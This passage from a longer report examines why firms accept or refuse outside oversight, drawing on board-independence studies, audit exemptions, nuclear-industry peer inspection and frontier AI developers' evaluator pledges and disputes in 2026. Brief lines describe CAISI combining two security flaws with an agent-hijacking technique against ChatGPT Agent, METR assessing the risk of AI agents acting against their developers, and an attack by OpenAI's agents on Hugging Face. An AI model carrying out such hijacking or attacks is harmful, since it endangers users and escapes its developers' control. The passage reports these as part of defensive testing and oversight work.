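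Owners can try to prevent this by giving the decision to a board that answers to them, but chief executives have some influence over who sits on it.

### How chief executives bargain for weaker boards

*The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) describes a model that Hermalin and Weisbach published in 1998. In the model, directors judge a chief executive's ability from the company's results. They can then hire a replacement, or negotiate with the executive over pay and over who joins the board. Afterward they choose whether to make the effort to gather more evidence of the executive's ability, and they can still dismiss the executive if that evidence is bad. More independent directors are more likely to gather this evidence.

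An executive wants a less independent board because more evidence can only increase the risk of dismissal. An executive who has done well is hard to replace and can therefore bargain for less independence. The directors concede independence more readily than pay, because they lose almost nothing when monitoring falls slightly below the amount they consider ideal. Directors who think eight meetings a year is ideal lose very little by holding seven, whereas every extra dollar of salary costs a full dollar. The model therefore predicts that successful executives end up with weaker monitoring, while unsuccessful ones risk being replaced.

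Ordering an outside safety examination is much like paying for more evidence. Adams and colleagues doubt that boards can detect managers' misconduct directly, and think boards at best depend on auditors, regulators and sometimes the press. If the model applies to safety, boards are least likely to order an examination when their company has recently done well commercially, even though commercial success is little evidence of whether the product is safe.

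Some evidence supports the prediction. Adams and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Boone and others, which found that boards were less independent at companies whose chief executives had served longer or owned more shares. Boards were more independent where outside directors owned more shares or the company's venture capital backers had a strong reputation. A study by Baker and Gompers found a similar pattern for executives' bargaining power in general, but not for their length of service. These are correlations, and an executive with a large shareholding may also need less oversight because the shares are a reason to run the company well.

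### Whether weak boards suit some firms

Adams and colleagues also give the case against treating a weak board as a failure. A company with a large board and poor profits would not necessarily do better by copying the small board of a more profitable company. It may operate in a dozen countries and need directors who know them, and its profits may be low for other reasons. Each company could already have the best board for its circumstances. On this view, a firm that declines oversight has probably judged correctly that it would gain little, since competition tends to eliminate firms that get such decisions badly wrong. Adams and colleagues accept that a firm can choose wrongly, and that the firms that survive are not necessarily run as well as possible.

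A weak board can even benefit the owners. In a model by Almazan and Suarez, after an executive has worked hard on a project, a strong board can cut the executive's pay by threatening to hire a replacement. An executive who expects this doesn't make the effort, but works harder if the board is too weak to make the threat.

All this concerns the owners' returns, not the harm averted. Owners can misjudge even their own interests for years where competition is weak, as it was for the Indian textile firms described earlier.

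### Strict governance as a signal

Good managers may invite scrutiny to distinguish themselves from bad managers, who fear it more. *The Core Corporate Governance Puzzle* (Fox, Gilson and Palia, 2019) argues that strict governance increases every manager's risk of losing their job, but increases it most for bad managers. Investors can therefore treat a manager's choice of strict governance as a good sign and weak governance as a bad one. Similarly, in the table above, the high-risk firm's executive expects to lose 15 times as much from dismissal as the low-risk firm's executive.

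Such a signal should matter most when investors have few other ways to tell good managers from bad. Fox and colleagues tested this with data from 1992 to 2006, using ratings that mark companies down for defences against hostile takeovers. They focused on 2000 to 2002, when accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies made investors unsure whom to trust. In those years, a change in a company's rating went with a much larger change in Tobin's Q, a measure of how much value a company creates, than a similar change did in other years. The effect was especially large at companies that spent heavily on research and development, which outsiders find harder to judge.

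Strict governance could also raise a company's value by making managers work harder or by removing bad ones. Fox and colleagues found no sign that investors thought it did either better during the scandals, so they concluded that signalling must explain the difference. This is an argument by elimination, so it fails if something else about those years made governance matter more.

If safety oversight works in the same way, managers of safe firms should volunteer for it, particularly when the public is worried and the product is hard to judge, which would produce favourable selection. But a manager gains from a signal only if people notice it, and the missing hygiene stickers in England suggest that they often don't.

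A good manager whom investors don't yet know may gain by inviting scrutiny to signal their ability, while an executive with a long record of success has little left to prove and can bargain for less scrutiny.

### Companies that had to change their boards

Forcing companies to have stronger boards should help owners if executives had bargained for weak boards at the owners' expense, and hurt them if companies had already chosen well. American companies faced such a rule after the accounting scandals, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to have only independent directors on their audit committees, meaning directors who neither work for the company nor have other significant ties to it. In 2003 the main stock exchanges began to require an independent majority on the whole board.

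Board oversight is only an analogy for safety oversight. Directors are supposed to protect the shareholders' investment, and the studies of this rule measured profits, sales and share prices, not injuries. They can show whether owners benefit when managers lose some control, but not how much harm an outside safety examiner would prevent.

*Director Ownership, Governance and Performance* (Bhagat and Bolton, 2010) studied at least 1,000 large companies a year from 1998 to 2007. Companies with more independent boards earned lower operating profits relative to their assets before 2002, but higher ones from 2003 to 2007. The later result came from the roughly one-third of observations in which a company had more independent directors than the year before. There was no significant relationship in the rest. Investors also reacted well when a company that had broken the audit committee rule nominated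 directors who would bring it into compliance.

The earlier, negative relationship may partly reflect self-selection. Bhagat and Bolton cite a 2002 study that found companies were more likely to add independent directors when they were performing poorly. Once the rules made healthy companies add them too, the relationship could have changed even if the new directors improved nothing. Bhagat and Bolton tried to rule out such explanations by using factors that affect a company's board but not its performance, but they admit that finding factors that meet this condition in theory is "close to impossible".

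Tosun (2021), in *Changes in corporate governance*, reached a less favourable conclusion by separating companies that the rule forced to change from those that already complied. At the 301 companies that had to change, the average share of independent directors rose from 49% to 68%. The more independent their boards became, the worse these companies did on profitability, sales relative to assets, and sales growth. The effect was worse at small companies with a single line of business, high-tech companies, and companies in financial difficulty. Tosun suggests that they lost useful advice from directors who knew the business. An earlier study by Wintoki, which Tosun cites, also found that the requirement reduced the value of small and young companies.

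Tosun's result is weaker than it first appears, because the harm shows up only when the analysis accounts for how independent each board was. A simpler comparison of the 301 forced companies with 671 compliant ones found no significant effect on profitability. The forced companies had also been more profitable than the others before 2003, so some of their later decline could have been a return to normal.

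Both studies use the same database of directors, so they differ mainly in which companies they compare. Bhagat and Bolton's positive result includes every company that added independent directors, whether or not it had to. Most companies already had an independent majority, so many of these additions were probably voluntary. Tosun isolates the forced changes. Both results could hold if independent directors helped the companies that wanted them and hurt many of those that didn't. The view that companies already choose their boards well would predict this pattern.

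The share prices don't fit that explanation well. Bhagat and Bolton cite a 2007 study by Chhaochharia and Grinstein, in which the companies furthest from compliance gained most when the new rules were announced. Either investors were too optimistic about those companies, or the later decline Tosun found had other causes.

Chief executives had reason to resist the reform whether or not it helped the owners. Bhagat and Bolton found that more independent boards were more likely to replace the chief executive after poor performance, both before and after the reform.

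### Small companies that can skip an audit

Section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also requires an independent auditor to assess a company's internal controls, the procedures that keep its accounts accurate, such as having one employee check another's payments. A 2010 law permanently made this assessment optional for companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands, according to *Internal Controls* (2013), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Managers of these companies must still report on their own controls, but no auditor has to check those reports.

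*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimated that the exemption saved companies $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. According to a summary by Freewritings.law (2018), the study covered 5,302 exempt companies. Of those that declared their controls effective, about 9.3% appeared to have ineffective ones. Audits under section 404(b) would have reduced that figure to 5.8%, preventing more than a third of the false assurances.

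Companies that didn't disclose their weaknesses also tended not to fix them, which Ge and colleagues estimate cost $719 million in lower operating performance, nearly twice the savings in fees. They also estimate that a $935 million fall in market value was delayed because investors didn't know about the weaknesses. Adding this to the $719 million would exaggerate the harm, because a delayed fall mostly moves the loss from investors who sell early to those who buy before the news comes out.

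Shareholders of every exempt company benefited from lower fees, which saved an average of about $73,000 per company over the whole period. Only shareholders of the companies that misreported bore the costs. Skipping the audit was therefore probably right for most companies and expensive for a minority. Investors couldn't easily tell the two groups apart, because both declared that their controls were effective. The estimates can't show whether managers of the misreporting companies hid the weaknesses or failed to notice them.

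Other studies found less benefit from the audits. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* compared companies worth less than $150 million. The smallest had to start reporting on their own controls, while slightly larger ones also had to have the audit. After the smallest companies started reporting, their risk of serious accounting errors fell more than that of the larger ones.

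In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, extended the exemption from the internal control audit to most companies with revenue below $100 million. The SEC expected this to exempt 373 more companies, including 78 banks that still needed a similar audit under another rule. McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues found in *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit* (2019, revised 2024) that newly exempt companies rarely bought the audit voluntarily. These companies showed no increase in weak controls or accounting errors compared with companies just above the revenue limit.

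McCallen and colleagues infer that the companies did not think the audit was worth its cost. That may well be right, but the managers who decide whether to hire an auditor are also the people who would face one. Fewer weak controls may be found when no auditor is looking for them, so the lack of an increase is only moderately reassuring.

Some companies seem willing to give up a lot to avoid the audit. Studies cited by the SEC found that companies close to the $75 million limit were more likely than similar companies to take steps that kept them below it. They released more bad news in the quarter that determines their status, paid out more to shareholders, invested less and increased the number of shares held by insiders. Giving up good investments is an expensive way to save an audit fee, so either the audit costs these companies much more than the fee, or their managers have other reasons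 to avoid it.

Investors do sometimes punish a company for opting out. The rules let a company leave a newly acquired business out of the assessment for a year. A study reported by the finance publication CFO found that acquirers' share prices dropped significantly on the day their annual reports disclosed the exclusion. TheCorporateCounsel.net's *SOX 404* (2018) describes another study that linked these exclusions to negative share returns. This fits the theory of Fox and colleagues, since investors read the choice as bad news. By contrast, a small exempt company that skips the audit reveals much less about itself, because nearly all similar companies skip it too.

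Many more companies may soon have this choice. In May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting about 81% of reporting companies, which account for about 6.5% of the value of publicly held shares. Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal* reports that public comments were divided. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objected that the proposal would make a temporary concession for new companies a permanent default.

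### Directors who are harder to sue

About half of US states have universal demand laws, which make it harder for shareholders to sue directors for harming the company. Delaware, where Boeing is incorporated, has no such law. After the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's shareholders sued over the board's oversight of safety, and current and former directors agreed to pay the company $225 million.

States adopted these laws at different times, beginning with Georgia in 1989, so researchers could compare companies with and without the protection. *How laws that prevent directors being sued make firms less likely to recall...* (2024) used more than 30 years of data on thousands of companies and found that those in states with the laws were about 30% less likely to announce a recall. When they did recall a product, they waited about 50% longer.

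The researchers found no improvement in companies' operations to suggest that recalls fell because products had become safer. Managers elsewhere may have ordered some unnecessary recalls only because they feared a lawsuit, but that wouldn't easily explain the longer delays. The effect was 10% weaker at companies where large institutions owned many of the shares, perhaps because such investors watch managers more closely.

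Even without these laws, directors seldom pay the full amount themselves. Adams and colleagues note that Enron's directors paid investors $168 million, of which insurance covered all but $13 million. WorldCom's directors paid $18 million out of $36 million themselves.

Removing the threat of lawsuits therefore seems to make managers slower to act on dangerous products. But the threat may not make them more willing to invite an examiner. A recall usually deals with a defect the company already knows about, while an examiner may find one it doesn't, and shareholders could later use the report to prove that the directors had been warned.

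## Rivals, shared reputation and the threat of regulation

Executives deciding whether to accept oversight also have to consider other firms. A rival may launch first while their company waits for an examiner, and their company may lose business after another firm's accident even if its own record is spotless.

### A game between two firms

In an invented example, two firms are about to launch competing products. Each must decide whether to accept an outside examination before it knows what the other will do. If both accept, each earns 4. If neither accepts, each earns 2, because buyers stay wary of both products. If only one accepts, it pays for the examination, launches late and earns 1, while its rival takes its customers and earns 5.

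Each firm does better by declining oversight, whatever the other does. Declining earns it 5 rather than 4 if its rival accepts, and 2 rather than 1 if its rival declines. So both decline and earn 2, although each would earn 4 if both accepted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Talking it over doesn't help, because a firm that trusts its rival's promise to accept still earns more by declining.

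Now suppose any firm that accepts examination gains 2, because buyers pay more for an examined product or insurers charge its maker less.

| Firm's choice | Earns if rival accepts | Earns if rival declines |
|---|---|---|
| Declines | 5 | 2 |
| Accepts, no reward | 4 | 1 |
| Accepts, reward of 2 | 6 | 3 |

With the reward, accepting earns 1 more than declining in both columns, so both firms accept and earn 6. Any reward above 1, or any penalty above 1 for declining, would make both firms accept, and neither would pay the penalty once both had accepted. The reward works like the sales premium R, so it also depends on buyers or insurers noticing which firms accepted.

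### When the two-firm picture misleads

Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, argues that an AI company that invests more in safety releases its models later, loses customers to rivals, and may lose the investors who pay for its next model. Thomas concludes that competition left Anthropic no choice when it weakened a safety commitment, but this conclusion is too strong if the firms differ.

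A firm with a long lead might earn 3 instead of 1 by accepting oversight alone, because few customers would leave during the delay. It might earn only 3.5 instead of 5 by declining alone, because it already has most of the market. With these payoffs, it accepts whether or not its rival does. Its trailing rival still has the original payoffs and declines.

Firms may also disagree about the danger. Suppose one firm expects an unexamined product to cost it an extra 2 in accidents. Declining oversight is then worth only 3 or 0 to that firm, so it accepts, even alone. A rival that expects an extra loss of 0.5 declines. The firms that accept are then the most worried, but not necessarily the most dangerous. A confident firm may be safe, or it may be wrong about itself, as many Indian textile owners were about their factories.

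Rivals that compete repeatedly can also sustain oversight if each accepts it for as long as the other does, and declines from then on if the other ever declines. A firm that breaks the arrangement gains 1 that year and loses 2 in every later year, so accepting is worthwhile if the firm values next year's profit at least a third as much as this year's. But each firm must be able to see what the other did, and the arrangement collapses if a firm expects one launch to decide the market.

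Declining alone may also be less profitable than the game assumes, because an accident at the unexamined firm could frighten customers away from both firms. If that lowers the payoff for declining alone from 5 to 3, each firm will accept oversight if it expects the other to, and decline if it doesn't. The firms' problem is then mistrust, and a commitment that each can verify may be enough to solve it.

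### When one firm's accident costs every firm

Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured how much chemical companies lose from each other's accidents. They studied 735 firms and 92 accidents that injured or killed someone between 1980 and 2000, excluding the Bhopal disaster. For each accident, they compared other firms' share prices over the next five days with the prices they would have expected without it.

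Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same branch of the industry about 0.3% of their share price. Between Bhopal and the launch of Responsible Care, they lost about 1.1%, roughly as much as the firm that had the accident lost on average over the whole period. After the launch, the loss was negligible. Barnett and King tested whether it shrank because memories of Bhopal had faded and found no sign of this. Only about 4% of their observations come from before the disaster, so the 0.3% figure is shaky.

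A shared reputation gives the industry a reason to want oversight, but it doesn't give each firm enough reason to accept an examination. For example, there might be ten firms that each lose $1 million whenever any of them has an accident. If an examination costs a firm $1 million a year and prevents an average of 0.3 accidents a year at that firm, the firm saves itself only $300,000 by accepting. It therefore declines, even though accepting would also save the other nine firms a total of $2.7 million. If all ten accepted, each would save $3 million a year at a cost of $1 million.

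Firms could also benefit from Responsible Care without joining it. Once the programme existed, an accident at a member's plant did less damage to other firms' share prices, and members were no better protected from other firms' accidents than non-members were.

Barnett and King suggest that the programme worked by informing people. Members gave thousands of plant tours, for example, and helped each other respond to emergencies. Since members did not cut pollution faster than other firms, the industry may have repaired its reputation largely without making its plants cleaner. Firms that share a reputation want to reassure the public, and outside inspection is only one way to do that.

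A shared reputation gives careful firms a reason to care about the most dangerous one. A customer can buy elsewhere, but a competitor that will suffer from the next accident has an interest in getting that firm inspected. Whether it can do so depends on what threats it can make.

### Self-regulation to avoid a law

Firms may also accept restrictions to prevent stricter ones. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled this for pollution in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (working paper 1998, final version 2000). In the model, firms first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. The public then decides whether to organise a campaign for a law. If it does, both sides lobby, and the outcome determines how much more the firms must clean up.

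Campaigning for a law is expensive, so firms can voluntarily do less than the law would require and still persuade the public not to campaign. The harder it is for the public to organise, the less firms need to do, and if it is hard enough they can do nothing. If organising is very easy, firms may prefer to fight the law, because doing enough to prevent a campaign would cost them too much. Firms that can't agree on a common standard pre-empt laws less often, since each would rather leave the effort to the others.

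Maxwell and colleagues found that when firms successfully pre-empt regulation, both they and the public can benefit. In an invented example, a campaign would win a law worth 10 to the public at a cost of 4, for a net gain of 6. Firms instead volunteer measures worth 7. If the public still campaigned, it would start from cleaner factories and end up with protection worth 10.5 in total, at a cost of 3.5. That also nets 7, so the public doesn't campaign. It gets weaker protection than the law would have provided, but is better off by 1 because it avoids the cost of a campaign. The firms also gain, since they would not have volunteered otherwise.

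This result holds only if voluntary measures don't weaken the public's threat to campaign. In the model, the threat survives if lobbying by one side has little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works. If firms volunteer measures worth only 5 to the public, and this makes legislators so reluctant to act that a campaign would now net less than 5, the public doesn't campaign and gets 5 instead of the 6 it could have had.

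The comparison is also with the law that lobbying would produce, not with an ideal law. In the model, lobbying already produces a law that is too weak, because members of the public outnumber firms and so leave more of the lobbying to each other.

The model also assumes that firms can't reverse their voluntary measures, for instance because the measures are built into their machinery. Oversight is easier to reverse. A firm can invite an examiner while legislators are drafting a bill and end the contract once the bill fails. The public would then have to start its campaign again. The model also treats all firms as identical, so it can't predict whether the riskiest firm would join the effort.

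For evidence, Maxwell and colleagues looked at 17 toxic chemicals whose emissions fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, even though American law did not restrict them. States with more conservation group members per head, which the researchers took as a sign that a law was more likely, had lower emissions for the same value of industrial output and made larger cuts. The researchers adjusted for the possibility that pollution affects how many people join such groups. But states with many conservationists may differ in other ways, and companies began publishing their emissions in these years, which could have shamed them into cutting back without any threat of a law.

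Pre-empting regulation with a voluntary plan can go badly. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling gave an example in its 2011 report. American electricity companies opposed rules on toxic coal ash and followed a voluntary plan from their own industry group instead. The federal environmental regulator stepped back, partly because of the plan. In 2008 a dam holding coal ash gave way in Tennessee and released more than a billion gallons, though a law might not have prevented the failure.

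The threat of regulation grew for AI developers in 2026. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that three states had passed laws on safety frameworks and that the Trump administration was regularly blocking frontier model releases on unspecified criteria. That summer, industry leaders proposed their own oversight bodies. In June, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) set out Google's idea for a federally supervised, industry-backed organisation that would set standards and verify voluntary audits. In July, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers.

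Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed regulating technology, preferred Hassabis's idea to direct government regulation. All this fits the theory of pre-emption, but a company gives up little by making a proposal that does not yet bind anyone. Google's version would also let a developer decline an audit.

### How nuclear operators came to inspect each other

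American nuclear operators, through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), have gone further than almost any other industry in accepting inspections that no law requires. After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission called for strict government standards and told the industry to set and police its own standards too. The operators founded INPO two months later, in December 1979.

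Nuclear operators had seen how much one company's accident could harm all of them. Barnett and King note that, as of 2008, American regulators had not approved a new nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. They also quote INPO's founding chairman as saying that each operator had become "a hostage of each other licensee". Operators around the world formed a similar association after Chernobyl, according to ANS's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

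At the time of the Deepwater Horizon commission's report, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying a site's data, two weeks at the site, and up to two more writing and reviewing the report. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. INPO could match industry salaries, so it did not struggle to hire experts as the government did. But its directors were mainly the utilities' chief executives, so it was external to each operator but not to the industry.

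INPO grades each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of the 26 utilities in a private room and read out all the grades. About 40% were 1s, 40 to 50% were 2s, and 10 to 15% were 3s or 4s. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant shutting down the plant, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the sites with a 1.

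The public never sees the grades, so a bad one doesn't scare customers. This limits L, the loss to an operator from a finding, and gives the operator less reason to keep inspectors out. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the inspections are any good. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has at times accused INPO of inspecting some plants too leniently and questioned whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

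#### The insurer

Nuclear plant operators jointly own an insurance company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which pays for damage to their plants, decontamination and interruptions to power production. NEIL staff may look at the grades that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gives each site, but only in INPO's offices, and NEIL charges lower premiums to sites with top grades. It also requires every operator to belong to INPO or to show that it has equivalent oversight. No operator has ever left INPO. According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, if one did, NEIL's board would quickly discuss withdrawing that operator's cover.

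The lower premium is like the reward in the two-firm game, and the threat to withdraw cover is like a penalty too large for anyone to risk. NEIL also has good reason to care about the riskiest plant, because the other operators would help pay for that plant's losses.

NEIL covers the owners' own losses but does not insure the neighbours against radiation. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) says the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what operators owe the public at the maximum insurance available. Thomas reports that private nuclear insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner, and that the government provides a further layer. NEIL's premiums still help to protect the neighbours, because an accident that harmed them would usually wreck the plant too.

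Good inspections can also save operators money in routine operation. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, cites 1998 modelling research which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Much of the benefit of oversight therefore goes to the firm that accepts it, which makes voluntary oversight much easier to achieve in nuclear power than in an industry where safety only adds costs.

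#### The regulator

INPO also works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. The two meet four times a year, and INPO tells the NRC about serious problems at particular sites.

Starting in December 1984, INPO inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep at work. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, which sent more letters and inspectors. INPO's concerns then prompted the NRC to shut the plant down. When the owner submitted a restart plan, a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Peer disapproval had not been enough to make the executives fix the plant, but it became very powerful once they needed permission to reopen.

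Automatic emergency shutdowns at American reactors have fallen sharply since the 1980s. The Deepwater Horizon commission partly credits the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), though the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also inspecting the same plants throughout that period.

#### New reactor companies

Start-ups' decisions about joining INPO may show how far its appeal depends on these pressures. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's approach without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers are more likely to see INPO as red tape because they haven't experienced its benefits.

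This isn't yet evidence that the riskiest firms stay out, because many of these companies have only designs and several said they might join later. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join the institute itself, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). But most of the newcomers have never operated a reactor, so they have no insurer's terms to meet and no plant the NRC could close.

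The NRC may also be relying more on INPO at a time when INPO covers less of the industry. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calls INPO's inspections "way more intrusive" than his own agency's, and has justified plans for fewer government inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Nieh once worked at INPO on loan from a utility, so he knows its inspections well but is not a neutral judge of them.

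### Aviation

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, conclude that industry consortia were key to making both nuclear power and aviation safer. Airlines have good reason to share safety information because many of them fly the same models of aircraft, so a fault found by one may affect the others. Reporting a fault also reveals little that would help a competitor win passengers.

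*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that European law requires aviation organisations to report safety incidents and provides for the exchange of those reports. A duty to report also protects honest airlines, which might otherwise look more dangerous than airlines that kept quiet. Because reporting is partly compulsory, it is hard, as with INPO, to separate what the voluntary groups achieved from what the authorities did.

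### What is missing without a regulator or a shared insurer

The Deepwater Horizon commission wanted the oil industry to create a safety body like the nuclear industry's INPO, but saw obstacles. Nuclear operators run a few known designs at fixed sites, so an engineer from one plant can assess another. Oil companies vary much more, keep moving to new places and technologies, and worry that inspectors would reveal secrets to competitors. They would also need assurance that cooperating on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims. The commission insisted that any new safety body be separate from the industry's main lobbying group, which had a record of opposing stricter safety rules.

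The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that coordinates work on risks, is a possible starting point for AI developers. According to Thomas, every major developer except xAI belonged to it in April 2026, but it has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government supervision. Inspectors would also find it harder to grade an AI model than a reactor. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* notes that AI abilities change quickly and that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than in aircraft.

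Without a regulator to turn to, an industry body can embarrass or expel a member that ignores it, but it cannot stop the member from selling. The other firms also have less reason to set up strict inspections, because there is no threat of a law to avert.

Without a shared insurer, a firm can leave the industry body and keep its insurance, and its rivals don't pay its claims. Creating such an insurer might not be enough. NEIL has an interest in safety because it insures its members' own property, which a nuclear accident destroys. A defective drug can injure thousands of people without damaging the factory that made it, so an insurer that covered only the factory would have no reason to ask whether the drug was safe.

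## What frontier AI developers have accepted and refused

AI developers have no shared insurer, and their industry body can't compel anyone to accept inspection. Several have let outsiders inspect them anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted the most and disclosed the most about the terms, which is why much of the record concerns them. Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft have disclosed less. Mistral, the leading French developer, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have disclosed very little.

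### Outside testing before the 2026 pledges

Two government institutes, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US and the AI Security Institute in the UK, test some companies' models before release under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI, which then had another name, in August 2024. When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said it had given the British institute early access to the model.

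Such tests can benefit the developer as well as the public. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user. CAISI's staff found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to attackers. When they combined the flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents, the attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The victims would have been OpenAI's customers, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to want the flaws found.

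CAISI also published tests of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. It didn't need the company's cooperation, because DeepSeek lets anyone download its models. A developer that does this can't easily refuse outside testing, but the testers get the model only after its release and don't see how the company trained it or decided to publish it.

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has seen more of what happens inside companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. The assessment examined the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

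METR has also reviewed Anthropic's own risk reports, and METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. One, published in May 2026, was unfavourable. Anthropic had assessed the risks from AI systems that automate AI research, relying partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and said the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR wider access than any other evaluator. METR did not lose its access after criticising Anthropic, but one case is weak evidence of how Anthropic treats critics in general.

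The December 2025 comparison of safety frameworks described earlier found firm commitments to outside review only at Anthropic and G42. Google, Meta and OpenAI therefore joined METR's pilot without having clearly promised such a review, and they can stop accepting reviews like it without breaking a clear promise.

#### The European code of practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter calls for developers of the most capable models to bring in independent outside evaluators. A developer can skip this step if its model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or if it searches early and can't find anyone qualified.

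The European Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest of the code as harmful to innovation. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the list.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond what the AI Act required. Meta joined METR's pilot a few months later, which suggests that it objected more to taking on obligations under European law than to involving outsiders.

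### From the February retreat to the White House accord

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The pledge did not involve outside oversight, but its withdrawal shows that a developer can make a safety commitment depend on what its rivals do.

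On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. His call followed a summer of security incidents, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. As a first step, he proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its internal models, records and staff. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment and give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI said the evaluators should have "editorial independence".

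Six days after the pledges, a group of evaluators and researchers set out what such access should involve. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

- Evaluators have full editorial control, are not owned or governed by AI developers, and do no other significant business with them.
- Each developer admits several evaluators with different expertise, who can say where they disagree.
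- Evaluators can speak freely to the company's board and publish their findings and evidence, subject to limited redactions.
- Developers don't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive them.
- Evaluators have access equivalent to that of senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

More than 200 researchers had signed the letter by mid-October. Some run or work for organisations that would do the evaluating, including Transluce, SecureBio and METR, so they had an interest in the outcome as well as experience of the problem. The letter cites posts by Amodei, Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as calls for embedded evaluation. None of these posts committed a company to the five conditions.

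On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Microsoft did not sign. The one-page document, which Trump called "morally binding", included independent evaluation among its four safety measures. It did not specify how the evaluations should work, so companies that disagreed about what evaluators could see or publish could all sign it.

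Apollo Research, another evaluator, was enthusiastic about the pledges but warned the next day, in its principles for embedded evaluations, that they might achieve little. It said evaluators might lack sufficient access and resources, and their findings might have little influence on a developer's decisions.

### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

By early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were trying to keep much of the control that they had publicly offered to give up. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said that talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October.

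Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

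In practice, there can be little difference between approving a report and redacting it. A company that can't change a report's conclusion may still be able to remove the evidence for it, because details that show how dangerous a model is can also be trade secrets. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

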